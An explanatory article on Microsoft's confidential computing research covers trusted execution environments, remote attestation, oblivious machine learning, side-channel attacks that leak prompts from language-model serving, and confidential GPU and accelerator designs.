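# Microsoft Research Cambridge's confidential computing research and its use for machine learning

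## The research group and how confidential computing works

Confidential computing protects data and code while a computer is processing them, even from whoever runs the computer. It matters most in the cloud, where customers rent machines that other people administer. A group at Microsoft Research Cambridge, in England, has published on it since 2014, first for general data analysis and soon afterwards for machine learning. The group is associated with the computer scientist Manuel Costa and now belongs to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

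Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network. In *Confidential Computing*, Fournet (2024), one of the group's senior members, calls data that is being processed "data in use". For a long time encryption did not protect this data, because processors normally compute on plaintext. For example, a hospital that wants to analyse patient records on a rented machine can encrypt them before uploading them, but it has to hand over the key to run the analysis. Anyone with administrator rights on that machine can then copy the records out of memory, including an employee of the cloud operator or an intruder who has broken into the operating system.

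Cloud operators have policies against this, and they guard their buildings. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* (2021), Russinovich, Costa and colleagues say large data centres are often physically safer than a customer's own premises. But some customers doubt that an operator is willing or able to enforce its own rules, and others fear subpoenas in the countries where it does business. Promises don't help these customers much, so they want a technical barrier.

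### Isolating a computation from its host

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area in which the processor protects code and data from all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. The hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and it can normally read everything inside them.

An enclave is a TEE that protects part of one application, as in Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions). As Schuster, Costa and colleagues explain in *VC3* (2015), the processor blocks code outside the enclave from reading or writing the enclave's memory, and it encrypts enclave data before they leave the chip for main memory. If an interrupt stops the enclave, the processor saves the register contents inside the enclave and clears the registers before the operating system takes over.

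A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine from its host. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both provide this protection. AMD first encrypted each virtual machine's memory, then its registers, and finally stopped the hypervisor from tampering with the map between a virtual machine's addresses and physical memory. The last step was necessary because a hypervisor can do damage without decrypting anything, for example by restoring an old encrypted page that the virtual machine then accepts as current. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes AMD's remedy, a hardware table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and lets only the owner write to it.

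Enclaves and confidential virtual machines differ mainly in their trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the security guarantee to hold. An enclave can hold a single function, but developers then have to split their application. A confidential virtual machine runs existing software unchanged, but its trusted computing base includes a full operating system and its services, and the virtual machine's own administrator can still read everything. The size of the trusted computing base can also vary greatly between enclave designs. Schuster and colleagues put about 5,500 lines of protocol code in each enclave, while an earlier system loaded a version of Windows 8 into the enclave, making its trusted computing base several orders of magnitude larger.

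### How the hospital decides to send its key

Isolation is no use to the hospital if the operator can load a program of its own into the TEE and ask for the key. Russinovich and colleagues call encrypting a virtual machine "largely security theater" unless the customer can check what is inside it. Remote attestation provides the check. It is a report, signed by the hardware, that lets a distant party see which code and configuration a TEE is running. For the hospital it goes roughly like this:

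1. The hospital reviews the analysis program, or has someone it trusts review it, and keeps a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved version.
2. The operator loads the program into a TEE. The processor hashes the initial memory contents during loading, so if the operator changes the program, the hash changes too.
3. The program generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests a report from the chip. The report contains the hash, the firmware version and a field that the program fills in itself, where it puts a digest of its public key and a random number from the hospital. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.
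4. The chip signs the report with a key that it derives from its own hardware secret.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the one it kept. If everything matches, it encrypts its data key under the program's public key and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the records inside the TEE, runs the analysis and encrypts the results.

Confidential computing depends on the hardware root of trust, the on-device component that holds the chip's secret identity and allows others to trust the chip's reports. Without it, the operator could imitate a trusted execution environment (TEE) in software and sign any report it wanted.

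A hospital with thousands of machines would automate this. It would write a key release policy, which states what a TEE must attest before it receives a decryption key, and have a service apply it. Russinovich and colleagues give an example of a policy that requires an SGX enclave on a particular platform version, in the German data centre, with certificates valid that day.

Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that the measurement on SEV-SNP typically covers only the virtual firmware that starts first, so a matching hash doesn't verify the operating system or the files that load afterwards. Engineers have since added hashes of the operating system's kernel and its start-up settings. Parma goes further for containers, which are packaged programs that a cloud operator starts and stops automatically. The customer lists every action allowed inside the virtual machine,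 and software in the virtual machine blocks anything not on the list. The attestation report includes a hash of the list, so the hospital's initial check also covers what happens later.

Attestation also doesn't show the hospital whether the approved program is well written. If the program has a bug that writes patients' names to an unencrypted log, the names leak even though the program runs in a TEE.

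### Who the adversary is, and what the hospital still trusts

Schuster and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the operator's software, can record and alter network traffic, can probe data once it leaves the processor, and runs any number of other jobs in the same cloud. This covers a dishonest administrator, a hostile fellow tenant and an outsider who has taken over the host. The hospital's protection against all of them depends on the chip and its firmware, the manufacturer that designed the chip and certifies its keys, and the code the hospital itself approved.

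The threat model excludes some attacks. The operator can always switch the machine off, so availability isn't guaranteed. VC3 also excludes attackers who physically open a processor in the operator's data centres. But an attacker could buy a processor elsewhere, spend months extracting its secret and then use that secret to impersonate a chip in the cloud. VC3 therefore required a second signature, from a special enclave that the operator sets up in each new machine, confirming that the machine is in its data centre. The hospital would accept a report only with both signatures.

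The most serious exclusion is side channels, which leak information through how a computation runs, such as its timing or memory accesses, rather than through its output. The operator is unusually well placed to exploit them because it allocates the machine's resources and can watch their use in fine detail. In early attacks on enclaves, researchers made pages of a program's code unavailable, watched which page it needed next, and inferred which branches it had taken on the secret data. Fournet calls side channels "an essential issue" that early hardware did little to address. The group's 2016 work on oblivious machine learning specifically addressed these leaks.

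Commercial clouds may also not fully live up to the model. Eisoldt and colleagues studied the confidential virtual machines of the major providers and found that all of them keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in attestation itself. Fournet describes how this happens on Azure's AMD machines. Azure places a small hypervisor inside the confidential virtual machine, at its highest privilege level, so that customers can run standard versions of Linux. The AMD chip measures this layer, so a change to it would show up in the attestation report, but the hospital still has to trust software from the company it was trying to exclude. I think this is more a matter of convenience than of any limit of the chips. Customers who need the operator fully excluded would need to check the attestation details before relying on the label.

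### Doing the same with cryptography alone

Some cryptographic methods need no trusted processor. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer, so the hospital would never release its key. In secure multi-party computation, several independent parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs, and the protection holds unless too many of them collude.

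Schuster and colleagues judged in 2015 that these techniques could not run general-purpose distributed programs without losing orders of magnitude of performance. TEEs are much faster. Johnson and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0 to 26% on real SEV-SNP processors, with a mean of 13% on a standard set of processor benchmarks. But by using a TEE, the hospital gives up a guarantee that rests on mathematics. A newly discovered flaw in a chip can break a TEE, while a homomorphic scheme fails only if someone solves a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, or if its software is faulty. In *Confidential Computing Proofs* (2024), Russinovich, Fournet, Costa and colleagues compare TEEs with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a result without seeing the data behind it, and concede that trusting hardware may be unacceptable for some applications.

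### From worms to enclaves

Costa's early work was on software security. In the 2000s, Costa, Miguel Castro and other colleagues studied how to contain internet worms and stop attackers from hijacking programs through memory errors, bugs that let a program write where it shouldn't. That work aimed to protect programs from malicious input. A program in an enclave also needs protection from the machine it runs on.

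VC3 (Verifiable Confidential Cloud Computing) was the group's first cloud system built on enclaves. Schuster, Costa and colleagues (2014) described it in a technical report that February, and the conference paper followed in 2015. VC3 protects jobs that use MapReduce, a common way of spreading a large calculation over many computers. Mappers process pieces of the input, and reducers combine the intermediate results. The user encrypts both the data and the code. Each computer runs its share in an enclave and receives the keys only after attestation. Hadoop, the software that schedules the job, runs unmodified and stays outside the trusted computing base.

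Protecting each computer separately isn't enough, because a dishonest operator could drop some of the input or feed it in twice. So every mapper reports which pieces it processed and sends each reducer a count of the results to expect. A verifier then checks that the job covered each piece exactly once and that every reducer received a message from every mapper. The researchers proved that if this check passes, the results that decrypt correctly are the complete and correct output. They also proved that an attacker learns at most the sizes of the encrypted items and the pattern in which intermediate keys (the labels that group results) repeat. In their example of counting votes between two candidates, an attacker watching the traffic could learn from this pattern how the vote split, though not necessarily who won.

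VC3's compiler reflects the group's older interests by adding checks against memory errors inside the enclave. The average slowdown was negligible without these checks, 4.5% with checks on writes, and 8% with checks on reads as well. These figures come from running seven applications on a real Hadoop cluster. SGX was emulated in software, so the figures are estimates of performance on SGX hardware, but the proofs don't depend on the emulation.

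Fournet was an author of VC3. Kapil Vaswani, who worked on secure databases and new forms of trusted hardware, joined Costa on several later systems, including EnclaveDB, a database that runs inside enclaves. Other projects extended TEEs to graphics processors, beginning with Graviton in 2018, and the Confidential Consortium Framework extended them to shared ledgers.

By 2021 the aim had grown well beyond individual systems. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, whose lead author, Mark Russinovich, is Azure's chief technology officer, argues that confidentiality should become the default for all cloud services, as common as the encryption of web traffic. In one example, several hospitals pool their records to train a model without revealing them to one another. The trained model is encrypted, and only another approved enclave can unlock it. The paper described the field as "in its infancy",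 and confidentiality is still not the default. Russinovich (2026), in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, lists AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines as generally available, but some ordinary Azure services, such as Service Bus, have confidential versions only in private preview.

### The move to Azure

The team is now called Azure Research – Security and Privacy and sits in the Azure Office of the CTO. Its page, Microsoft's *Azure Research* (2019), last revised in October 2025, gives no date for the move. The author notes to the 2021 article by Russinovich and colleagues still placed Costa at Microsoft Research Cambridge, but Parma listed him and his co-authors under Azure Research in February 2023, so the move came between the two. The team stayed in Cambridge, and Microsoft's *Senior Researcher* (2025) advertisement, from December of that year, was for a post with the team there.

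Microsoft credits the team with direct contributions to confidential containers, Azure Confidential Ledger, confidential computing on GPUs and the Always Encrypted feature of its SQL database. It also credits the team's earlier work on Control Flow Guard, a defence against program hijacking that protects most of Microsoft's software. This is the company's own account and doesn't separate the researchers' share from the product teams'. The link between research and product is easy to trace for containers, since Johnson and colleagues published the design and the code behind the Azure service.

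Costa is now a vice president and distinguished engineer, according to Microsoft's *Confidential Consortium Framework* page. The team's list of members still includes Fournet but not Vaswani. In 2025 and 2026, Costa and several colleagues also worked on securing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. Microsoft lists their paper *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* among those at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

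## Oblivious multi-party machine learning: proofs and measurements

The operator can see which memory addresses an enclave accesses even when the memory is encrypted, and VC3 did not prevent this leak. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), by Ohrimenko, Schuster, Fournet, Vaswani, Costa and colleagues, prevented it for five common machine-learning algorithms.

In oblivious multi-party machine learning, several parties, such as hospitals, train one model on their pooled records without trusting the cloud operator or one another. They agree on a training program, release their keys once attestation confirms that an SGX enclave is running it, and receive the trained model in encrypted form.

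Memory addresses alone can reveal a lot about the data. A decision tree, for example, classifies a patient through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to a node at a different address. An operator who knows the tree's layout in memory can follow the addresses and work out the patient's answers without decrypting anything.

### A test for leaking nothing

An algorithm is data-oblivious if its visible memory, disk and network accesses reveal nothing about the private data beyond agreed public parameters, typically sizes such as the number of records and the number of training iterations.

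Ohrimenko and colleagues make this exact with a simulator. Call the ordered list of accesses that algorithm $A$ makes on private input $x$ its trace, and let $p$ stand for the public parameters. Then $A$ is data-oblivious if an efficient program Sim exists such that, for every input $x$ with those parameters,

$$\mathrm{Trace}_A(x) \approx \mathrm{Sim}(p),$$

where ≈ means that no efficient observer can tell the two apart. Sim never receives $x$. If it can still forge a convincing trace, the real trace can't be telling the operator anything about $x$ that $p$ doesn't. The definition allows randomness, so an algorithm may shuffle its data and produce a different trace on each run.

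The smallest example is the larger of two secret numbers. Ordinary code tests whether x > y and then jumps to one of two instructions, one returning x and the other y. Those instructions have different addresses, so an operator who can follow them learns which number was larger. The oblivious version has no jump:

1. `ogreater(x, y)` loads both numbers into processor registers, compares them there and leaves the answer, 1 or 0, in another register.
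2. `omove(answer, x, y)` uses a conditional-move instruction, which the processor executes in either case. The result is x if the answer is 1 and y if it is 0.

The primitives compare numbers in registers, which the operator can't see, and they run the same instructions in the same order whichever number is larger. The simulator only has to output that fixed order. The researchers wrote the primitives in assembly language, which keeps a compiler from replacing them with conditional jumps.

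### Interleaving the ratings

Matrix factorization, a method for recommending films or products, needed a more sophisticated technique. The method gives every user and every item a profile, which is a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the user's profile by the item's. Each training iteration adjusts the users' profiles using the items they rated, and the items' profiles using the users who rated them.

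If the program processes ratings one user at a time, the moments when it switches profiles reveal how many ratings each user gave. One safe alternative is to sort all the ratings and profiles obliviously in every iteration, so that each updated profile is next to the ratings it will be used with. Oblivious sorting makes the same comparisons whatever the data, but it is slow, and training repeats it over many iterations.

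Ohrimenko and colleagues instead spread each user's entries evenly through the list. Suppose user a gave four ratings and users b and c gave one each. Equal interleaving produces a, a, b, a, c, a. If this list is cut into three blocks of two, each block introduces one new user, first a, then b, then c. In the grouped list a, a, a, a, b, c, the blocks would introduce one, none and two. With the interleaved list, a program can therefore handle one new profile per block, on a schedule that depends only on the totals. Who rated what doesn't change during training, so the program can do the computationally intensive sorting beforehand and reuse the layout in each iteration.

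The other algorithms need simpler changes. For some training methods that draw records at random, the oblivious versions shuffle the whole data set first and then read it in order, so the operator can't link a training step to a particular record. Elsewhere the program makes dummy updates that leave the numbers unchanged, or scans a whole array to fetch one entry.

### What it cost

The researchers ran everything on one machine with a quad-core Intel Skylake processor and 94 MB of usable enclave memory. The table lists the run time of each oblivious version relative to the same task on plaintext without protection. A support vector machine (second row) learns a boundary between two classes, and k-means sorts records into groups around moving centres.

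| Algorithm | What ordinary code can leak | Oblivious replacement | Relative run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Branches that depend on a record | Shuffling and branch-free functions | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | Which records change the model | An update for every record, sometimes a dummy | 1.08 |
| k-means | Which group a record joins | An update for every group, mostly dummies | 2.99 |
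| Decision trees | The path through the tree | Array scans | 31.1 |
| Matrix factorization | How many ratings each user gave | Interleaved profiles | 115 |

Ohrimenko and colleagues report a small overhead for neural networks but give two different figures: below 0.3% in the text and 3% in the table, where it is listed as 1.03. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), whose paper *Privado* describes a later Microsoft system for neural networks in enclaves, interpret the smaller figure as the overhead of obliviousness alone. The two figures would then be consistent if the enclave and encryption accounted for nearly all of the 3%.

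The overhead varies widely between algorithms because they access memory differently. Neural networks and support vector machines spend most of their time on arithmetic that touches the same addresses whatever the data, so their memory accesses reveal little. Decision trees and matrix factorization do little arithmetic and many lookups, at addresses that depend on the data. Grover and colleagues put the 2016 paper's overhead for the enclave and encryption, without obliviousness, at no more than 91%, so the factors of 31 and 115 come almost entirely from hiding the memory accesses.

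Matrix factorization, the slowest result, was still much faster in an enclave than with cryptography. One oblivious iteration took 8 seconds on 100,000 ratings. Ohrimenko and colleagues cite two cryptographic systems, one that took 2.9 hours per iteration on 15,000 ratings and one that took 2,048 seconds on 32,000. Per rating, the enclave was about 8,700 times faster than the first and 800 times faster than the second. These ratios are rough, because the systems ran on different hardware and the time per rating changes with the size of the data, but the enclave would still be faster after a large correction. Unlike the enclave, the cryptographic systems don't require anyone to trust Intel.

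More recent work on large language models reaches a similar conclusion. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes TEEs as the only pragmatic way to protect inference, and Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation too slow for interactive use in *OTRO*.

The proofs cover algorithms, but a programmer can still implement a proven algorithm wrongly. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore recorded and compared their programs' memory traces. At first, some traces that should have matched differed, which exposed implementation mistakes that the researchers then fixed. The final traces support the claim that the code is oblivious, though test runs can't cover every possible input.

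### What the trained model gives away

The 2016 paper excluded timing and power consumption. Two runs can access the same addresses but differ in how long an instruction takes or how much current it draws, and the simulator test does not cover either difference.

It also excluded what the finished model reveals. Every hospital receives the model, and a model can memorise some of its training data. In a membership-inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record uses the model to work out whether that record was in the training set. If all the patients in the set had the same disease, learning that a patient was in it reveals their diagnosis. Even perfect obliviousness doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses the model that the parties agreed to share.

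The standard reply is differential privacy. A training procedure $M$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the procedure would produce much the same model if any one patient's data were left out. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, adds noise to the adjustments computed from the training data at each step. More noise gives more privacy but makes the model less accurate. An attested program could add this noise inside the enclave, so the two techniques combine well.

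Choosing the amount of noise is hard because $\varepsilon$ doesn't correspond to any particular attack. Microsoft's *DP-SGD Calculator*, built on work by Giovanni Cherubin, Shruti Tople, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and others, uses the training settings to calculate how well a model resists membership inference. Its score, called Bayes security, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attacker learns nothing new from the model. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, a score of 0.9 means the attacker can guess correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees every update during training and that the data set contains the most exposed records possible. Most real attackers see only the model's answers, so actual resistance is probably higher than the score indicates.

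In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues from the same team run membership-inference attacks on a model and use the attacks' errors to estimate $\varepsilon$. This works because differential privacy limits how accurate an attack can be: the false-negative rate plus $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate must be at least $1 - \delta$. If an attack wrongly labels 10% of non-members as members and misses 40% of members, and $\delta$ is negligible, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least 6 and $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.8.

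In practice, both error rates are uncertain because they are estimated from a limited number of trials. The older method puts a separate interval around each rate and takes the extreme combinations, which makes the interval for $\varepsilon$ wider than necessary. The Bayesian method uses the joint distribution of the two rates. In one example it gives a 90% interval from 0.522 to 1.268, narrower than the older method's.

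But *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which builds on this approach, stresses that such an estimate depends heavily on the attack's power to tell members from non-members. A weak attack makes a leaky model look private. The hospitals still need the noise for a guarantee against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Privado and neural-network inference

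Neural networks can leak information, even though protecting the 2016 network added almost no overhead. Grover and colleagues tested for leaks during inference, the use of a model after training. They looked at ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Popular software libraries implemented it with a branch, so the trace showed which neurons were active.

In their test, the attacker posed as a customer, submitted 10,000 images, recorded the trace for each, and trained a simple classifier to predict the model's answer from the trace. On other people's encrypted images, the classifier was right 97% of the time for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs. The models under attack, which had access to the images themselves, were right 99% and 79% of the time. The test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker has the full address trace, but the researchers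 also explain how an operator could collect the same signal from page faults.

In the code examined, every branch that depended on the input either assigned a value or did nothing, so the repair was easy to automate. Privado finds these branches and replaces them with conditional moves, the instruction behind `omove`. Unlike the 2016 work, it also handles max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image. Across 11 networks, the average overhead was 17.18%, of which obliviousness contributed about 1%. Most of the rest came from swapping pages in and out for models too big for enclave memory. AlexNet, an image classifier, ran 90% slower.

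Privado covers only inference, and it also excludes leaks through timing and the model's answers. Within those limits, it confirms that obliviousness adds little overhead for networks that do the same work on every input.

### Language models and their lookups

Large language models also consist mostly of matrix multiplication. But some of the other steps depend on the input, and they leak information about it in the newer confidential virtual machines too.

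One such step comes before the model runs. The tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues attacked this lookup inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The operator first sends its own prompts to learn where each token's entry is in memory, which took about six hours. It can then read other people's prompts from the memory addresses the lookups access. On 500 single-sentence questions, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original with one model and 94.2% with another, and more than half the questions were recovered perfectly. The tokenizer normally runs on the main processor, so moving the model to a GPU doesn't prevent the attack.

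Intel and AMD don't regard this as a failure of their chips. In its notice on *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks by following the company's guidance. AMD, in its own notice, classes the techniques as already known and out of scope. Developers therefore still have to prevent the leaks in their own software, as they did in 2016.

Hornetz and colleagues tried an oblivious table and found that it made lookups 53 to 369 times slower. They consider this acceptable because a lookup still takes only microseconds and, for short prompts, the model's own computation takes up most of the time. Lee and colleagues disagree. In their tests, a better-tuned version of the same approach still made users wait 3.1 times as long, on average, for the first token of a reply.

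Their own design stores the table in a secretly shuffled order and never reads the same position twice before reshuffling. Reshuffling is slow, but a tokenizer's table never changes, so the system can keep several shuffled copies and refresh the used ones while the GPU works on earlier parts of the prompt. For prompts of realistic length, the waiting time matched that of an unprotected system on three of the four models tested. The operator still learns roughly how long the prompt is.

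Other leaks come from shortcuts inside the model. Many neurons output zero for a given token, and some serving software saves time by not loading their weights. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) observed which weights such software loaded inside a TDX virtual machine, the same signal Privado's attack used. By following just 100 neurons, they reconstructed prompts and replies with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a maximum of 1. The attack requires that the system take this shortcut on an ordinary processor and that the attacker have the underlying model's weights. Both are plausible for services built on public models. Loading every weight would stop the leak but lose the time saved.

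Expert routing poses the same choice on a larger scale. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of 64, which cuts computation by 85%. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) inferred the routing from hardware side channels. They used it to identify private details in medical prompts with 99.8% success and to reconstruct 92.8% of replies. They worked on ordinary processors and GPUs without a TEE, so their results don't show that the same measurements are possible from outside a TEE.

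An attacker who obtains the routing can recover most of the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) assumed a complete record of the experts chosen and recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages. The model they studied picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. These choices can carry up to 363 bits of information per token, though they estimate the actual figure at no more than 206. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes fewer than 18 bits.

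The 2016 approach would run every expert on every token and discard the unwanted results, which is equivalent to making dummy updates. This would require eight times as much expert computation for this model, defeating the purpose of having experts. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest padding the work and balancing memory accesses, but didn't measure the overhead. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports that padding each layer reduced routing leakage to near chance level in a model for genome data. It also runs the experts under homomorphic encryption, so cryptography may be becoming practical for parts of a model.

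Hiding memory accesses may not be enough when a model's experts differ in size. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits the way a processor powers down its matrix unit when the unit is idle, which is the kind of channel the 2016 paper excluded. In a small model with two experts of clearly different depth, the attack always identified the chosen expert. Experts of equal size would be harder to tell apart.

Routing can also reveal training data. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning data leaves a lasting signature in how a model uses its experts, and that an attacker can recover this signature through ordinary queries. Oblivious code wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to see the machine's memory.

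## Confidential AI accelerators: prototypes, products and attacks

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, and a TEE on the main processor doesn't protect data sent to these chips. If the hospital's training program runs in an enclave and hands its heavy arithmetic to a GPU, the patient records cross the PCIe bus, which connects the processor to its devices. Someone with physical access to the server can read or alter them there. Once the records are in GPU memory, the driver controls them, and the driver is ordinary system software that runs outside the enclave. It decides where each program's data go and maintains the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. An operator who tampers with the driver can add the hospital's pages to another program's page table, and that program can then read the records.

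A confidential virtual machine doesn't solve this by itself. It puts the driver inside the protected area, but the hypervisor still assigns devices to virtual machines.

### Graviton and the ownership of GPU memory

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed moving control of the page tables from the driver to the GPU's command processor, the unit that fetches commands from the host and passes them to the rest of the GPU.

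Encrypting GPU memory the way SGX encrypts main memory would have used up bandwidth and capacity, which GPUs need for their speed. Server GPUs have their memory in the same package as the cores, and the silicon connections between them are extremely hard to tap, even with physical access to the chip. Volos and colleagues therefore trusted on-package memory and left its contents in plaintext, so they didn't have to change the cores or the memory controller.

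The user's software, running in a CPU TEE, starts by creating a secure context, a set of GPU resources tied to the user's key:

1. The software sends the GPU a public key.
2. The command processor generates a fresh secret key, encrypts it under that public key and returns it in a signed report. The report also lists the firmware version and whether debugging is on. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer burned into the GPU.
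3. The software checks the report, recovers the secret key and encrypts every later command with it. A counter exposes any command that the operator drops, repeats or reorders.

The driver still chooses where data go, but it has to ask the command processor to make the change. The command processor keeps a table recording which context owns each 4-kilobyte page. The table is much like the one AMD uses for confidential virtual machines, and it is stored in memory that neither the host nor GPU programs can reach. The command processor rejects any request to map one context's page into another, and it wipes pages before a new owner gets them. For a GPU with 6 GB of memory, the table takes up 12 MB, or about 0.2%. The operator can still destroy a context, which ends the job but reveals nothing.

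No GPU had these features, so the researchers emulated them on existing NVIDIA cards by interrupting the host whenever the new hardware would have acted. They report overheads of 17% for an image classifier, 26% for a program that prices financial options and 33% for a network trained on handwritten digits. The 17% figure also assumes a hardware decryption engine, whose effect they estimated. With commands decrypted in software, training the classifier took 53% longer, because it launches many short GPU programs and each launch needs its own decryption. The prototype ran the user's software outside an enclave, which leaves out the enclave's overhead, but emulation made memory management slower than it would be in real hardware. The 17–33% range is a reasonable estimate of the overhead on a working confidential GPU.

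### ITX and the untrusted host

Graviton needs a CPU TEE to hold the user's software and keys. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) presents ITX (IPU Trusted Extensions), which does not need a CPU TEE. Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore built ITX into the hardware of the GC200, an accelerator that Graphcore calls an Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip.

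An ITX job has the whole device to itself until it ends, so no other tenant can run alongside it and observe its use of shared resources. This wastes little capacity, since most AI jobs need at least one full accelerator anyway.

The compiler also decides in advance what each of the chip's 1,472 cores does, when data move between them and when the chip reads from the host. On a GPU, host software makes many of these decisions while the job runs, so the user has to trust that software. With ITX, the compiled program contains all of these decisions, and the parties can check it beforehand. If several hospitals train a model together, each can compile the agreed source code itself and confirm that it gets the same program.

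The hospitals then encrypt their data and upload it to the untrusted host. They check an attestation report from the accelerator's own root of trust, send the accelerator their keys, and can then go offline. The host only passes encrypted blocks back and forth. Each block carries a unique number, and the program checks that the numbers arrive in the expected order, so the host can't replay old data unnoticed.

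Vaswani and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, but this holds only for longer jobs. They trained three image classifiers on a development board. The largest took 1,123 seconds to train in confidential mode and 1,089 seconds without it, an overhead of 3%. The smallest had an overhead of 58%. Judging by their throughput figures, it took about 92 seconds instead of 58 seconds, so confidential mode added about 34 seconds to both jobs. Nearly all of that is one-time work such as attestation and loading keys, so it would hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks.

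ITX was also 13 to 17 times as fast as a 48-core SEV-SNP virtual machine. Most of that advantage comes from the accelerator, which was 12 to 20 times as fast as the same processor when neither had protection. Still, the comparison shows how much speed customers lose if they have to stay on a CPU to get confidentiality.

The researchers list several gaps in the prototype. An attacker with physical access could target the connection to the root of trust, which is a separate chip on the board, or the links between IPUs, which carry unencrypted data. They say later versions could put the root of trust on the main chip and encrypt the links. The software used only one of the board's two IPUs, couldn't securely resume an interrupted job and skipped a planned check of the program after decryption.

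Inference is harder for this design than training. Each encryption engine holds only 16 keys at a time, which is enough for a few hospitals but not for a chatbot with thousands of users. Vaswani and colleagues suggest a small trusted server that collects users' requests and re-encrypts them in batches, which would bring a CPU TEE back into the system.

### From the A100 to the H100

NVIDIA's products do depend on a CPU TEE. The first step was a feature of the A100 GPU called Ampere Protected Memory, which reserves a region of the on-package memory and blocks the host and other GPUs from reading it. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes how a confidential virtual machine connects to it:

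1. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and its hardware root of trust measures the firmware.
2. The NVIDIA driver, running inside the CPU TEE, requests an attestation report. A security microcontroller on the GPU signs the report with a fresh key, which the device's permanent key endorses.
3. The driver checks that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product running known good firmware.
4. The driver and the microcontroller agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can read.
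5. The driver encrypts data with the session key and places them in ordinary memory outside the TEE, because the GPU can't read the TEE's own memory.
6. The microcontroller fetches the data, decrypts them and copies them into the protected region, where the GPU computes on plaintext at full speed.

Azure offered virtual machines with up to four such GPUs in a private preview. Microsoft described the A100 feature as protecting confidentiality and expected the next generation, Hopper, to protect integrity as well.

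The H100 belongs to that generation. As Vaswani and colleagues describe it, its root of trust is in the GPU package, it encrypts and checks traffic between itself and the CPU, and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine still attests the GPU and sets up the channel. Customers can keep their existing software, but the virtual machine's operating system and the NVIDIA driver become part of the trusted computing base. Microsoft announced a preview of H100 confidential virtual machines in November 2023 and made them generally available in 2024. According to Su's NVIDIA post *Now in General Availability*, Azure was the first cloud to offer them, initially in two regions and for small to medium-sized models such as Llama 2 and the speech recogniser Whisper.

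*Confidential LLM Inference* measured throughput losses of 4 to 8% for language models on H100s, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. This fits the design, in which most of the extra work is moving data to and from the GPU. The losses are well below Graviton's estimates, but Graviton's tests used much smaller networks on older cards, where transfers and kernel launches take up a larger share of the running time.

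It is hard to establish how much of this design came from Microsoft. Microsoft says its research group defined the vision for confidential GPUs in two papers, Graviton and the 2016 paper on oblivious machine learning. Graviton describes trusted on-package memory, a root of trust on the GPU and encrypted traffic, all of which appear in NVIDIA's later products. But the 2016 experiments used no GPU, and none of Graviton's authors worked for NVIDIA. NVIDIA's products also lack Graviton's most distinctive feature, page-by-page ownership, and isolate much larger units. Vaswani and colleagues say only that Hopper and ITX share the same core principles. Both companies describe years of joint work on bringing the GPUs to Azure, but NVIDIA's engineers could still have arrived at much of the chip design independently.

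### Protecting a whole rack

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. A model with 397 billion parameters needs about 397 GB even at one byte per parameter, roughly five times the memory of an 80 GB A100. Operators split such a model across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results constantly, so the links between chips also need protection, which ITX did not provide.

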